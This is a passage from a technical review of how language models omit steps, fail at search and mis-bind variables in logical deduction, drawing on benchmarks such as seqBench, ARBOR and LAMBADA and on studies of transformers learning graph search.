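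The study's training experiment bears more directly on omissions. Jiang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, only on one-premise inferences. Qwen's score on these inferences rose from 39% to 91%, and Llama's rose from 31% to 90%. But the training did not teach either model to combine two premises. On syllogisms, which require this, Qwen's score fell from 35% to 32% and Llama's from 34% to 32%. Scores on some longer deduction tests improved, by 10 points for Llama on one test and by much less elsewhere.

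### Missing actions in a maze

Omissions are easier to count when the correct answer is a long list. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) used route-finding problems in which Bob has to reach Alice through a maze of rooms, some behind locked doors. A model has to work out that it needs a key before it can open a locked door, much as a rule's condition must be met before its conclusion follows. The task differs from logical deduction in that picking up a key changes the situation, whereas applying a rule only adds a conclusion, and the answer is a plan rather than a truth value.

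In one of the simpler examples, Bob starts in room A1 and Alice is in C2. The only route goes through A2, B2, B1 and C1. The door into C2 is locked, and the key is in A2. The correct answer has ten entries, including the start and the rescue. If a model omits the step of picking up the key, it can still get the other nine entries right, and each will be sensible on its own, but Bob will not be able to open the door into C2.

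Precision and recall describe this kind of error. Precision is the share of the model's actions that belong in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's actions that the model lists. The forgotten key gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 90%. In mazes of 40 by 40 rooms with two keys, the precision of Llama 4 Maverick, a general model from Meta, generally stayed high as routes grew longer, while its recall fell steeply. Its errors were mostly missing actions, and it seldom added unnecessary ones. Recall can't show why an action is missing, however, because a model that stops halfway will also have high precision and low recall.

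A single error can be both an omission and an invalid step. In one maze, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moved Bob directly between two rooms that had no door between them, skipping several rooms and a locked door. The move left out actions from the correct route and also broke the maze's rules. Someone who looked only at the illegal move could easily misclassify the error.

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved over 70% of problems with routes of 40 to 60 actions when every statement was relevant, but about 20% when half the statements were distracting. Its responses did not get longer when distracting statements were added. However, some of these statements were false, such as those describing connections that don't exist, so a model that relied on them could fail even if it reasoned correctly.

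### How errors add up over length

For every model, the share of problems solved fell sharply as routes got longer. Ramezanali and colleagues summarize the fall for each model with a formula for the probability of solving a problem of L actions:

```
P(L) = exp(-L / L0)
```

L0 is a length specific to the model, and when a route is that long the model solves about 37% of problems. It was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. (L counts actions, most of them moves to the next room, so an L0 of 85.7 says nothing about coping with derivations of depth 85.)

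The formula has a simple reading. Suppose each action succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. Two actions then succeed with probability p × p, and L actions with probability p to the power L. Setting p equal to exp(-1/L0) gives exactly the formula above. For Gemini 2.5 Flash this makes p about 98.8%, an error about once in 86 actions. The fitted curves work out as follows:

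| Actions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 89.0% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 62.7% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 31.1% | practically 0 |
| 200 | 9.7% | practically 0 |

A model that is right 98.8% of the time at each step fails more than a third of 40-step problems. To solve 90% of 100-step problems, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time per step. On this reading, long problems are hard only because they give the model more chances to make a mistake.

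Another seqBench finding contradicts a fixed chance of error per step. Ramezanali and colleagues recorded where the first error came in each response, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash made its first error earlier when the whole route was longer. An error at step 5, for example, was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. With a fixed chance of error, the first error would come at step 5 with probability p⁴ × (1 − p), about 1.1%, regardless of the route's length. Among failed attempts alone, the share with a first error at step 5 would shift in the opposite direction from the one observed, falling from 5.3% on 20-step problems to 1.8% on 80-step problems, because a longer route has more later places to fail.

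The formula can still fit because many different processes produce the same curve. Suppose a model starts with either a good plan or a bad one that goes wrong in the first few moves, and that bad plans are more common for longer routes. If they become more common at the right rate, the share of problems solved will follow exp(-L/L0) exactly, even though the 98.8% is only an average and no step has a 1.2% chance of error.

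The fit is also only approximate. For routes of 40 to 60 actions, Gemini's curve gives a success rate of 50% to 63%, but the rate was over 70% in the experiment on distracting statements when there were no distractors. Success may stay above the curve at moderate lengths and then drop faster, as it would if each step were more error-prone in longer problems. The difference may also come from using a different sample of problems.

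The two accounts have different practical implications. If the chance of error per step is fixed, cutting an 80-step problem into four 20-step problems gains nothing, because four successes at 79% each come to 39%, the same as one attempt at 80 steps. If length itself makes the early steps worse, cutting the problem up should help, as long as someone can find the right places to cut. Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that this is why prompts that break a problem into parts often work. They also added OpenAI's GPT-5 to the study shortly after the model's release in 2025 and found the same pattern of decline.

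### Chains through a thousand rules

A benchmark from August 2026 comes closer to deduction and tests more recent models. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated 4.94 million nonsense rules about animals, places and possessions, which no model could know in advance. For the main tests, they put 1,000 of these rules in the prompt and asked questions that needed only a few, so nearly all the rules were distractors.

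One of their cases is a clear omission. The question is how many "ashen frosts" a big fox has in a celestial garden, and the answer depends on four rules:

1. A big fox has 7 ashen frosts.
2. Anything in a celestial garden becomes deeply starving.
3. Anything deeply starving drops 3 forbidden voids.
4. Each forbidden void lost costs 2 ashen frosts.

The fox therefore has 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The model found the first rule and answered 7. It never established that the fox was starving, so it never got to the voids. Unlike InstructGPT's response about the zumpuses, this one contains no wrong turn, but the model stopped as soon as it had a number that could be an answer.

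Yu and colleagues also compared questions that need a single rule, sets of independent questions with partial credit, and chains in which each result feeds the next:

| Model | Rules written in | Single rule | Independent questions | Chains of 2 to 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | symbols | 98% | 86% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | English | 80% | 91% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | symbols | 90% | 91% | 51% |
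| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 83% | 86% | 64% |

Chains were the hardest for both models in both formats. Omissions probably account for part of this, and Yu and colleagues attribute Claude's lead on chains partly to its missing fewer rules. But the scores also reflect every other kind of error, so they don't measure the omission rate.

The maze scores can at least be used to test whether chains are harder than the individual rules they combine. Yu and colleagues print a four-link chain that uses five rules. If GPT-5.5 applied each symbolic rule as accurately as it did in the single-rule questions, it would get such a chain right about 90% of the time, but it averaged 35% on symbolic chains. In English, the same calculation gives 33%, which is below the 47% GPT-5.5 achieved. So only the symbolic chains look harder than the rules they combine, though each single-rule score comes from only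 50 questions.

Some apparent omissions may not be errors. In another case, a duck with 10 "muddy livers" becomes severely depressed, and under one rule it will then "get" 2 eternal souls. Under another rule, whoever "gains" 1 eternal soul gets 3 muddy livers. The answer key treats "get" and "gain" as the same and arrives at 16. The model's response mentions the second rule and its different wording, then gives 10 as the answer. Yu and colleagues count this as a broken chain. In the symbolic version, however, `Get_Eternal_soul` and `Gain_Eternal_soul` are different predicates. No substitution makes them identical, so a Prolog program would stop where the model did. The prompt has no instruction to treat them as synonyms. Such strict reading could help explain why both models did worse on chains in symbols than in English.

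The same difficulty affects the study's proposed remedy. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the rules again before each step of a chain. With 1,000 rules, it solved 71% of symbolic chains and 72% of English ones, more than either of the much larger models. This would be expected if the larger models fail because they don't look for the next rule. But the small model had also trained on 111,200 questions generated from the same collection of rules, and could have learned from them that "getting" counts as "gaining".

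A simpler comparison avoids that problem because it involves no training. Yu and colleagues gave three models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, only the rules that each question needed. Across all question types, the models averaged between 74% and 90%, compared with between 46% and 67% when they had to find those rules among 1,000. Much of the error with a large set of rules therefore comes from failing to find the next rule. The models still lost between 10% and 26% of the marks when they had no rules to search through.

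## Why models miss a derivation that exists

A model can miss a rule because the list is a thousand rules long, but two models also failed to find the derivation in the coptic_church program, which has only 21 rules. DeepSeek-R1 never went back to try Matthew, and InstructGPT never went back to the rule it had skipped on the zumpus problem. In both cases, each step was sound until the model had to go back. One explanation is that language models are poor at search, which involves choosing what to try next and remembering what is still untried.

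### A wrong turn in six lines

Search is easier to study with a graph. Draw every statement as a node and every rule application as an arrow from the statement it uses to the statement it yields. A derivation is then a path along the arrows from a given fact to the query. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, illustrate this with an example about a mammal called Alice, which translates into this program:

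```
mammal(alice).
has_fur(X)      :- mammal(X).
sheds(X)        :- has_fur(X).
warm_blooded(X) :- mammal(X).
warm_blooded(X) :- bird(X).
can_shiver(X)   :- warm_blooded(X).
```

The query is `can_shiver(alice)`. A search that follows one path at a time might go like this:

1. Two arrows leave `mammal(alice)`, one to `has_fur(alice)` and one to `warm_blooded(alice)`.
2. Fur looks relevant, since fur and shivering both have to do with cold, so the search goes there.
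3. From `has_fur(alice)` the only arrow leads to `sheds(alice)`, and no rule has a condition about shedding.
4. The search returns to `mammal(alice)`, where one arrow is still untried.
5. That arrow leads to `warm_blooded(alice)`, and the next one to `can_shiver(alice)`.

Backward chaining, which starts from the query, has the same problem. It soon requires proving `warm_blooded(alice)`. Two rules can conclude this, but the one about birds leads to a dead end. In PrOntoQA's terms, the wrong turn is a valid but misleading step, so a model that stops after step 3 and answers "unknown" has made no mistake before its answer.

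The difficulty of a choice depends on how far ahead one has to look. Saparov and colleagues call this distance the lookahead and define it as

```
L = min( |P|, max |S| )
```

where |P| is the length of the path to the goal and max |S| is the length of the longest other path from the start that shares no further node with P. In the example, the path to shivering and the path to shedding both have length 2, so L is 2. Looking one step ahead shows fur and warm blood, with nothing to choose between them. Looking two steps ahead shows that only warm blood leads to shivering.

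This picture is exact only for rules with a single condition. The deadwood rule in the coptic_church program needs both a `rocks` statement and a `-launching` statement. Arrows would run from both to the conclusion, but a path through only one would not prove it.

### What small transformers learned

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, and in each layer an operation called attention copies information between tokens' lists. Each pass through the layers produces one new token. After writing "Alice has", a model must therefore choose between fur and warm blood in a single pass, unless it has already explored the options in writing.

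Saparov and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn to make this choice. They trained small transformers from scratch, using only graph problems. Each problem listed the arrows of a graph in random order and named a start and a goal, and the model had to output the next node on a path between them. The goal was always reachable, so "unknown" was never the right answer. The main models had six layers, handled graphs of up to 41 nodes and were trained on 883 million examples.

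Performance depended heavily on the training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A model trained on such graphs did poorly on longer lookaheads, even ones that had occurred in its training, such as 5. Saparov and colleagues then built "balanced" examples, in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and superficial clues, such as the number of arrows at a node, did not reveal the answer. A model trained on these was almost perfect on every kind of test graph. A model trained on balanced examples with lookaheads only up to 12 handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

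To find out how the successful models worked, the researchers changed individual attention links and individual parts of the input, and recorded which changes affected the result. They then pieced together the chain of operations behind each answer. On 2,000 test problems the same procedure accounted for almost all of the trained models' answers, and the analysis did not find it in an untrained model. For every node at once, the model keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it. In each layer it merges that set with the set of a node at its edge. On the Alice program an idealised version of this looks as follows:

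| Node | Reachable in one step | After one merge |
|---|---|---|
| `mammal` | `has_fur`, `warm_blooded` | also `sheds`, `can_shiver` |
| `bird` | `warm_blooded` | also `can_shiver` |
| `has_fur` | `sheds` | no change |
| `warm_blooded` | `can_shiver` | no change |

The model can then pick `warm_blooded`, the only neighbour of `mammal` whose set contains the goal, so it never enters the fur branch and doesn't need to backtrack. Each merge can double the distance covered, so the reach can grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 within a few layers. The trained models did not always merge the largest sets, probably because they had more layers than their training problems required. This explains why the model trained up to lookahead 12 could not go much further.

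In another experiment, the researchers kept the model at eight layers and raised the maximum graph size, training 14 copies from different random starting points for each size. As the graphs grew, the chance that a copy learned the task (reached 99.5% accuracy on its training problems) fell almost to zero. Eight layers were enough to represent the solution, since eight rounds of doubling could cover 256 steps, far more than a graph of a few dozen nodes needs. Training usually failed to find that solution.

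Larger networks did not help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) improved faster at first and then got stuck at the same mediocre level. The time they took to get past it had no visible relation to their size. Rewriting the problems as English sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" gave the same pattern, as did using a network design closer to that of current language models.

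Saparov and colleagues also let the models write out their search, in two ways. In depth-first search (steps 1 to 5 above), the model saw the nodes visited so far and predicted the next one, which might mean going back. In selection-inference, it first chose a visited node with an unvisited neighbour and then named the neighbour. These tasks were easier, and three layers were enough to learn depth-first search at every graph size tested. But larger graphs still made learning harder. Larger models learned depth-first search from fewer examples, but total computation rose because each example took more computation. In the abstract, they describe this as a failure of chain of thought to solve the problem, though for depth-first search, at least, writing out the steps did make the task learnable.

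### Which graphs and which data teach connectivity

Later work suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models a complete table of the links between nodes in a graph and asked, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them. Unlike rule applications, these links have no direction, but some pairs are unconnected, so "no" can be the right answer.

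A standard two-layer transformer trained to predict which nodes are connected in random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new random graphs. It got nearly none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten with every node linked to all the others in its group. The model had learned the shortcut that two nodes with many links each are probably connected. This usually holds in random graphs but always fails for nodes in different halves of the two-group graph.

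Ye and colleagues explain this with a proof about a simplified transformer. Each layer multiplies three copies of the current table together, so the distance covered triples with each layer, from 1 to 3 to 9. With L layers, the model can be right on every graph whose diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes) is at most 3^L. If its weights are not negative, it must fail on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. A ten-node chain has diameter 9, so the two-layer model that failed on these chains could have solved them.

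A two-layer transformer trained to judge whether nodes in a graph are connected failed on separate chains because many of its training graphs had paths longer than it could follow. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the model, only a shortcut gives the right answer, so training strengthens the shortcut. Without such pairs, training weakens the shortcut because it wrongly labels unconnected nodes as connected. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by training the same architecture only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, after which it solved the separate chains. Training graphs could also be too easy: one-layer models can reach distance 3, but they did not learn to do so when their training graphs stopped at distance 2.

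Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, studied the case where the graph never appears in the prompt. The model has to learn the graph during training, only from pairs of nodes labelled as connected or not. This is closer to asking a chatbot about facts it learned beforehand than to giving it a program. With 100 nodes arranged in a two-dimensional grid, the models were almost perfect on pairs they had not seen. With the same number of nodes in ten separate chains, they got about 80%. Larger models did no better, but longer chains helped, and accuracy came close to 100% with 200 or more nodes.

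Roy and Saparov attribute the gap to geometry. In a grid, nodes can be given coordinates so that a path from one node to another exists exactly when no coordinate decreases, which a model can check by comparing numbers. Two coordinates are also enough for separate chains, although Roy and Saparov argue that these have no such simple layout. For example, the chains A→B→C and D→E→F can have the coordinates A = (1, 4), B = (2, 5), C = (3, 6), D = (4, 1), E = (5, 2) and F = (6, 3). From A to C both numbers go up. From A to D one goes up and the other goes down, so there is no path. The models didn't find such a layout.

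A lack of examples is a more likely reason, and Roy and Saparov themselves use it to explain why longer chains are easier. A 10-by-10 grid of nodes has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten nodes have only 450. Ten chains of twenty nodes have 1,900.

### Learning to go back

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (November 2026) prove that one layer is poorly suited to written-out depth-first search and that two are enough. This is because of how a prompt lists the arrows, with each arrow's source in one token and its target in the next. To move on from `mammal`, a model has to find an arrow whose source is `mammal` and read off its target. A single layer can find the source, but the target is in another token, which has no record of where its arrow came from. On graphs with many arrows, a one-layer model can compensate only if its size (attention heads times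 width times numerical precision) grows as N², where N is the number of nodes. A two-layer model needs a size of only about N log N. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, the sizes are about one million for one layer and ten thousand for two.

In the two-layer design, the first layer copies each arrow's source into its target's token. The second layer gives every possible next node a score, using two attention heads. One head gives a high score to each neighbour of the current node and cancels it if the node has already appeared. The other gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived. On the Alice program this produces the route

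```
mammal, has_fur, sheds, has_fur, mammal, warm_blooded, can_shiver
```

`sheds` has no neighbours, so the search takes the lower-scoring option and backtracks. It backtracks again at `has_fur` because `sheds` has already appeared. At `mammal`, the unvisited `warm_blooded` gets the high score.

Additional layers let a model look ahead. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps in total. A three-layer model can look 2 steps ahead, which is enough to skip Alice's fur, and a ten-layer model can look 129 steps ahead.

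Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer design, though under very favourable conditions. The first layer is fixed in advance, only part of the second layer learns, and all training problems are relabelled copies of one carefully chosen graph. In a simulation with 16 nodes, the trained model chose a correct move in each of 64,325 situations taken from 300 random graphs. But the guarantee covers only new graphs with the same number of nodes and does not establish how much longer training takes as that number grows, so it is compatible with the finding that larger graphs make learning harder.

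These results don't transfer directly to a model like DeepSeek-R1, because the trained networks were tiny and saw only graphs, and none of the experiments included a rule with two conditions. Large models have dozens of layers, which these constructions suggest is ample depth for a five-step derivation, but they may not have learned a good search procedure from ordinary text. If most inferences in that text need only a step or two of lookahead, it may resemble the random graphs on which the small models learned to search badly. Saparov and colleagues predicted that standard training would not produce transformers that solve the search task, though they allowed that much larger models might behave differently. The reasoning models of 2026 get near-perfect results on short derivations, which makes the prediction look too strong for those, but their performance declines at depth 20, so the question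 remains open for long derivations.

### Rejected branches in long chains of thought

Reasoning models write out their exploration and backtracking, so researchers can examine their searches directly. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the Qwen3 family, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version. The test set had 1,000 logic puzzles about who lives in which house (ZebraLogic), 1,362 puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 (24 Game), and 1,664 planning problems such as restacking blocks (PlanBench). The model attempted each problem three times.

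A second language model labelled every step of each chain of thought, for example as deriving a result, assuming something, checking a result or rejecting an option. An ordinary program then replayed the labels to build a tree of the original model's search. Because all the problems have checkable solutions, the program could also determine at each point whether a branch might still lead to a correct answer.

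Two kinds of error are relevant to missed derivations. In an infeasible derivation, the model derives a result that its established results do not permit. In a false rejection, it gives a false reason for rejecting a branch that could still succeed. A related error is abandonment, in which the model stops pursuing a workable branch without refuting it. The figures below cover 11,718 attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model, except for the top row, which includes the problems used to develop the method.

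| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a correct answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 25.6% |
| Infeasible derivations the model never checked | 59% | 44% | 40% |
| Infeasible derivations it checked and let pass | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Infeasible derivations its first check caught | 5% | 24% | 31% |
| Wrong answers that rest on an infeasible derivation | 35% | 65% | 79% |
| Correct answers that rest on one | 15% | 1% | 13% |
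| Falsely rejected branches the model revisited | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Abandoned branches it revisited | 43% | 71% | 22% |

Infeasible derivations occurred about once in a hundred steps, and 74% of attempts contained at least one. Among attempts of the same length on the same task, those with an infeasible derivation had 2.9 times the odds of a wrong answer. The model's own checking did little to prevent these errors.

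DeepSeek-R1's error with the rocks rule was a false rejection. Models rarely returned to a branch after writing down a reason for giving up on it, though they often returned to branches they had merely drifted away from. False rejections did not make wrong answers more likely (their odds ratio was 0.87, where 1 is neutral), but they do seem to waste effort. After a typical false rejection, the model used 37.5% of the attempt's tokens before it returned to the branch or finished. That figure overstates the waste because it includes useful work on other branches.

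The tasks may explain why rejection did so little harm. A 24 Game puzzle often has several solutions, and a house puzzle has many routes to its single solution, so a model can often succeed without the branch it rejected. The coptic_church derivation requires the rocks rule, and the model could answer "unknown". A false rejection probably does more damage there, but the puzzle results don't measure how much more.

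Time spent in dead ends also mattered. On questions where the model finished some attempts and ran out of tokens on others, the median unfinished attempt spent about twice as many tokens on branches that could no longer succeed as the median finished attempt did.

Increasing model size reduced only some of these errors. Infeasible derivations and false rejections became rarer per step from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but neither fell clearly from 8 to 32 billion. The rate of abandoned branches did not fall at either stage. This fits the finding that larger networks did not learn search more easily. Yet the share of correct plans on PlanBench rose from 2.6% to 25.6% to 57.1% across the three sizes, so models can improve a great deal while these errors remain about as frequent.

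Some labels are more reliable than others. When four language researchers reviewed samples, they confirmed 78% of the steps labelled as unsupported, a category that includes infeasible derivations and false rejections. They confirmed only 32% of the abandonments, partly because it is rarely possible to tell from the text alone whether a branch could still succeed. They reviewed only 11 false rejections and wrongly recorded checks combined, and confirmed eight. Li and colleagues tuned their labelling to the Qwen3 family, so the rates may not hold for other models.

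### Giving the search to a program

If search is what models lack, they should do better when something else does the searching. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, had already tried this with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. An ordinary program carried out backward chaining and kept track of what was untried. It called on the language model only for four small tasks, each explained to the model by a few worked examples:

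1. Fact check. The model looks for a given fact that settles the current goal. If there is one, the program returns "proved" or "disproved". If there is none and the program has reached its depth limit, it returns "unknown".
2. Rule selection. The model picks out the rules whose conclusion fits the goal. The program sorts them with the shortest first.
3. Goal decomposition. The model turns the conditions of a rule into subgoals, and the program runs the whole procedure on each one, with the depth limit lowered by one.
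4. Sign agreement. If every subgoal is proved, the model decides whether the rule's conclusion agrees with the goal or contradicts it, which gives "proved" or "disproved".

If a subgoal fails, the program tries the next rule, and it returns "unknown" when no rules remain. In the Alice example, it might try the rule about birds before the one about mammals. The fact check finds nothing about `bird(alice)` and rule selection finds no rule for it, so the program moves on to the mammal rule. The program detects the dead end and keeps track of the remaining rules, so the language model doesn't have to.

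Kazemi and colleagues compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with Selection-Inference, an earlier method that calls the model repeatedly but works forwards, adding one conclusion each time. Two of their test sets were PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, a collection of artificial facts and rules in English. The table shows accuracy on the deepest problems (depth 5) as a multiple of the chain-of-thought score, calculated from the relative gains they report:

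| Method | Direction | Calls to the model | ProofWriter, with "unknown" | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | forward | one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Selection-Inference | forward | many | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LAMBADA | backward | many | 1.44 | 1.37 |

LAMBADA also did 43% better than chain of thought on problems that people had rewritten in more natural English. Its advantage was much smaller on ProofWriter problems without "unknown" answers, where chain of thought gave the right answer almost as often. But when the researchers read 50 of those correct chain-of-thought answers at depth 5, only 28% had a correct proof, and 48% relied on facts or rules the model had made up. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct.

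Breaking the work into many calls was not enough by itself, since Selection-Inference did worse than a single chain of thought. It often wasted calls by repeating conclusions. In the ProofWriter problems where it missed an existing proof, only 29% of its five-step attempts contained five different conclusions, and in 7% all five were the same. Working backwards was not enough either. When the researchers asked for a chain of thought that ran from the goal to the facts, the model answered about as accurately as before, but its proofs were substantially worse.

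Backward search and a program to manage it helped in combination, which supports the search explanation for the models of 2022. But each call also gave the model a narrower question and less text to read, which may have improved its answers independently of search. The method needed far fewer calls than Selection-Inference, about a twelfth as many at depth 5, but many more than chain of thought, which needs only one.

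The program did not remove every source of error either. When Kazemi and colleagues tested the four tasks separately, the model did worst at rule selection, followed by goal decomposition. Fact checking was 94% accurate when the model could pick one fact and almost perfect when it could pick two, and sign agreement was also nearly perfect. With a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, fact checking and rule selection got much worse, but the other two tasks did not. They suggest this is because fact checking and rule selection require comparing one goal with every fact or rule in the list. With 8 billion parameters, all four tasks got worse, and some results were close to guessing.

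To select a rule, the model performs unification in ordinary language, and the program can't repair an error in that step. If the model fails to match the rule about mammals to the goal `warm_blooded(alice)`, that rule never enters the list of alternatives, and the search ends without finding the derivation.

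## Wrong values for variables

Researchers often blame failures like LAMBADA's missed rules, along with several others, on faulty unification. That label covers at least five different mistakes, and they lead to different wrong answers. A slightly larger family can illustrate them:

```
parent(gus, ann).
parent(ann, eve).
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cal).
parent(fay, dan).
guardian(eve, dan).
grandparent(X, Y)       :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
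great_grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), grandparent(Z, Y).
```

In each pair of lines below, the upper line is correct and the lower line contains the mistake.

```
% the wrong individual (Z should be bob)
goal:    grandparent(ann, cal)
tries:   parent(ann, eve), parent(eve, cal)

% one variable with two values (Z is bob, then fay)
facts:   parent(ann, bob), parent(fay, dan)
writes:  grandparent(ann, dan)

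% two rules' variables confused (Z is still ann from the other rule)
step:    great_grandparent(gus, cal) :- parent(gus, ann), grandparent(ann, cal)
tries:   grandparent(ann, cal) :- parent(ann, ann), parent(ann, cal)

% arguments reversed
fact:    parent(bob, cal)
writes:  parent(cal, bob)

% two predicates treated as one
fact:    guardian(eve, dan)
writes:  parent(eve, dan)
```

Setting Z to Eve, or leaving it as Ann from the other rule, gives a valid instance of the grandparent rule. Its conditions fail, so nothing false follows. The mistake matters only if the reasoner then gives up, in which case it will probably answer "unknown". The other three mistakes lead to conclusions that the program doesn't support. Setting Z to Bob in one condition and Fay in the other makes Ann Dan's grandparent, and so does treating Eve's ward Dan as her child. Treating Cal as Bob's parent as well as his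 child makes Cal a grandparent of Cal. These mistakes are more likely to lead to a confident "true".

### Which of these are unification errors?

Treating `guardian(eve, dan)` as a `parent` fact and reading a fact backwards are both failures of unification in the strict sense, because no substitution makes the condition and the fact identical. When Z gets two values, each condition matches a fact on its own, but the two substitutions contradict each other. Keeping Ann in place of Z is a failure to rename the variables before unifying. Choosing Eve is a search error rather than a unification error, because `parent(ann, eve)` unifies with `parent(ann, Z)`.

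The label is also imprecise because most test programs have variable-free facts, so forward chaining on them needs only matching. But the coptic_church program requires full unification when a reasoner works backwards, because the deadwood rule needs `rocks(V0, V1)` and the rocks rule concludes `rocks(V2, V2)`. If we rename V2 to W, the most general unifier sets V0 and V1 to W and leaves W unbound. DeepSeek-R1 tried only Scott, so it in effect used a less general unifier.

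Few studies directly measure how well language models unify expressions. The evidence so far comes from studies that each bear on only one or two of the five mistakes. A direct test would be easy to build. An experimenter could give a model pairs such as `rocks(V0, V1)` and `rocks(W, W)`, ask for the most general unifier or a statement that none exists, and check the answers with a program. Some pairs should fail to unify only because a variable occurs twice, as `p(V, V)` and `p(ann, cal)` do.

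### Counting the choices

A rule with k variables has n^k instances when there are n individuals. With four individuals, a rule with three variables has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 instances, and a rule with four variables has 256. With ten individuals, the four-variable rule has 10,000.

The coptic_church program has four individuals. Of the seven rules in its derivation, three have four variables, three have three variables and one has one variable. Substituting individuals for the variables gives 768 + 192 + 4 = 964 instances, and the derivation uses seven of them.

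A solver doesn't go through all 964, because the facts narrow the choice. Take the arsenic rule:

```
arsenic(V0, V1) :- slope(V0, V2), -wall(V0, V1), -changing(V1, V3).
```

The fact `slope(savannah, scott)` sets V0 to Savannah. The next condition then needs a `-wall` fact that begins with Savannah, and `-wall(savannah, matthew)` sets V1 to Matthew. The last condition needs a `-changing` fact that begins with Matthew. Database programmers call this matching on a shared variable a join. The reasoner has to carry each value from one condition to the next and reject facts that fit a condition alone but conflict with a value already set. With ten `parent` facts, the grandparent rule has 100 ordered pairs of facts to consider, and only pairs with the same value for Z satisfy the rule.

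A chain of one-place predicates doesn't require a model to keep track of variables. The PrOntoQA problem about Fae has rules such as `carnivore(X) :- cat(X)`, and X is always Fae. Deleting X everywhere, so that the rule becomes `carnivore :- cat`, would not change the answer. A model can't choose the wrong individual or give X two values, because Fae is the only individual. It can't reverse the arguments of a predicate that has only one, and carrying X over from another rule does no harm. Of the five mistakes, only confusing two predicates remains possible. A perfect score on such a test shows that a model can follow rules in sequence, but doesn't show whether it can handle variables.

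Two-place predicates don't always help. In the long Prolog programs of Al-Negheimish and colleagues, a model could reverse arguments but never had to look for an individual.

Tests on family trees give some idea of how much a shared variable lowers accuracy. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports 2024 results from Li and others. The language models they tested were right 47% to 100% of the time when asked whether someone has a father, which takes a single lookup. They were right 0% to 49% of the time about uncles, where a model has to find a parent and then that parent's brother. The uncle question also takes more steps, so the shared variable (the parent) doesn't explain the whole gap, and the models are now old.

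### "Indiscriminate unification" and later error studies

The phrase "indiscriminate unification" comes from Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*. They trained T5, a 3-billion-parameter Google language model, to take two sentences and write a conclusion that follows from both. A separate search procedure decided which sentences to combine. The material was elementary science in English.

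The model sometimes combined the two sentences even when they were unrelated. For example, it combined "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" with a sentence defining "in a short amount of time" as similar to "rapidly", and concluded that an earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly. The first sentence doesn't mention speed, so the definition did not apply. Someone who knows about earthquakes might not notice the error, because the conclusion is true.

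Bostrom and colleagues also found a case where the model reversed the roles. Given two garbled sentences about offspring inheriting a scar from their parents, it wrote that the parents will inherit the scar. The paper describes such mistakes as uncommon unless the input is already faulty.

The paper gives no rate for indiscriminate unification. Three annotators judged 100 steps from the full system and accepted 82% of them, so errors of all types made up about 18%, and indiscriminate unification can't have been more common than that. Without an extra round of training on some 120,000 examples of substitution, 74% of steps were valid. This fits the idea that training on substitution helps, though with 100 steps per system the eight-point gap could be partly luck. The paper also suggests training the model on pairs of sentences that should not be combined.

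A study from 2026 sorts the errors of a much stronger model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSEVAL*, collected questions that GPT-5.2 had answered wrongly and generated new questions with the same difficulty. Some of the questions were about knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts much like `parent(ann, bob)`. On 64 of 1,200 such questions, GPT-5.2 went wrong although the facts it needed were there. Three of the seven categories for these errors resemble the mistakes above:

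| Category | What the model does | Closest variable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop composition failure | skips, adds or misorders a step, or gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | wrong individual, but also omitted steps |
| Relation directionality confusion | treats a relation as its inverse | reversed arguments |
| Path confusion | follows a shorter path that doesn't match the question | two predicates treated as one |

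The composition failure category includes both wrong values and skipped steps, so even an exact count would not give the rate of wrong values. GPT-5.2 assigned the labels to its own mistakes.

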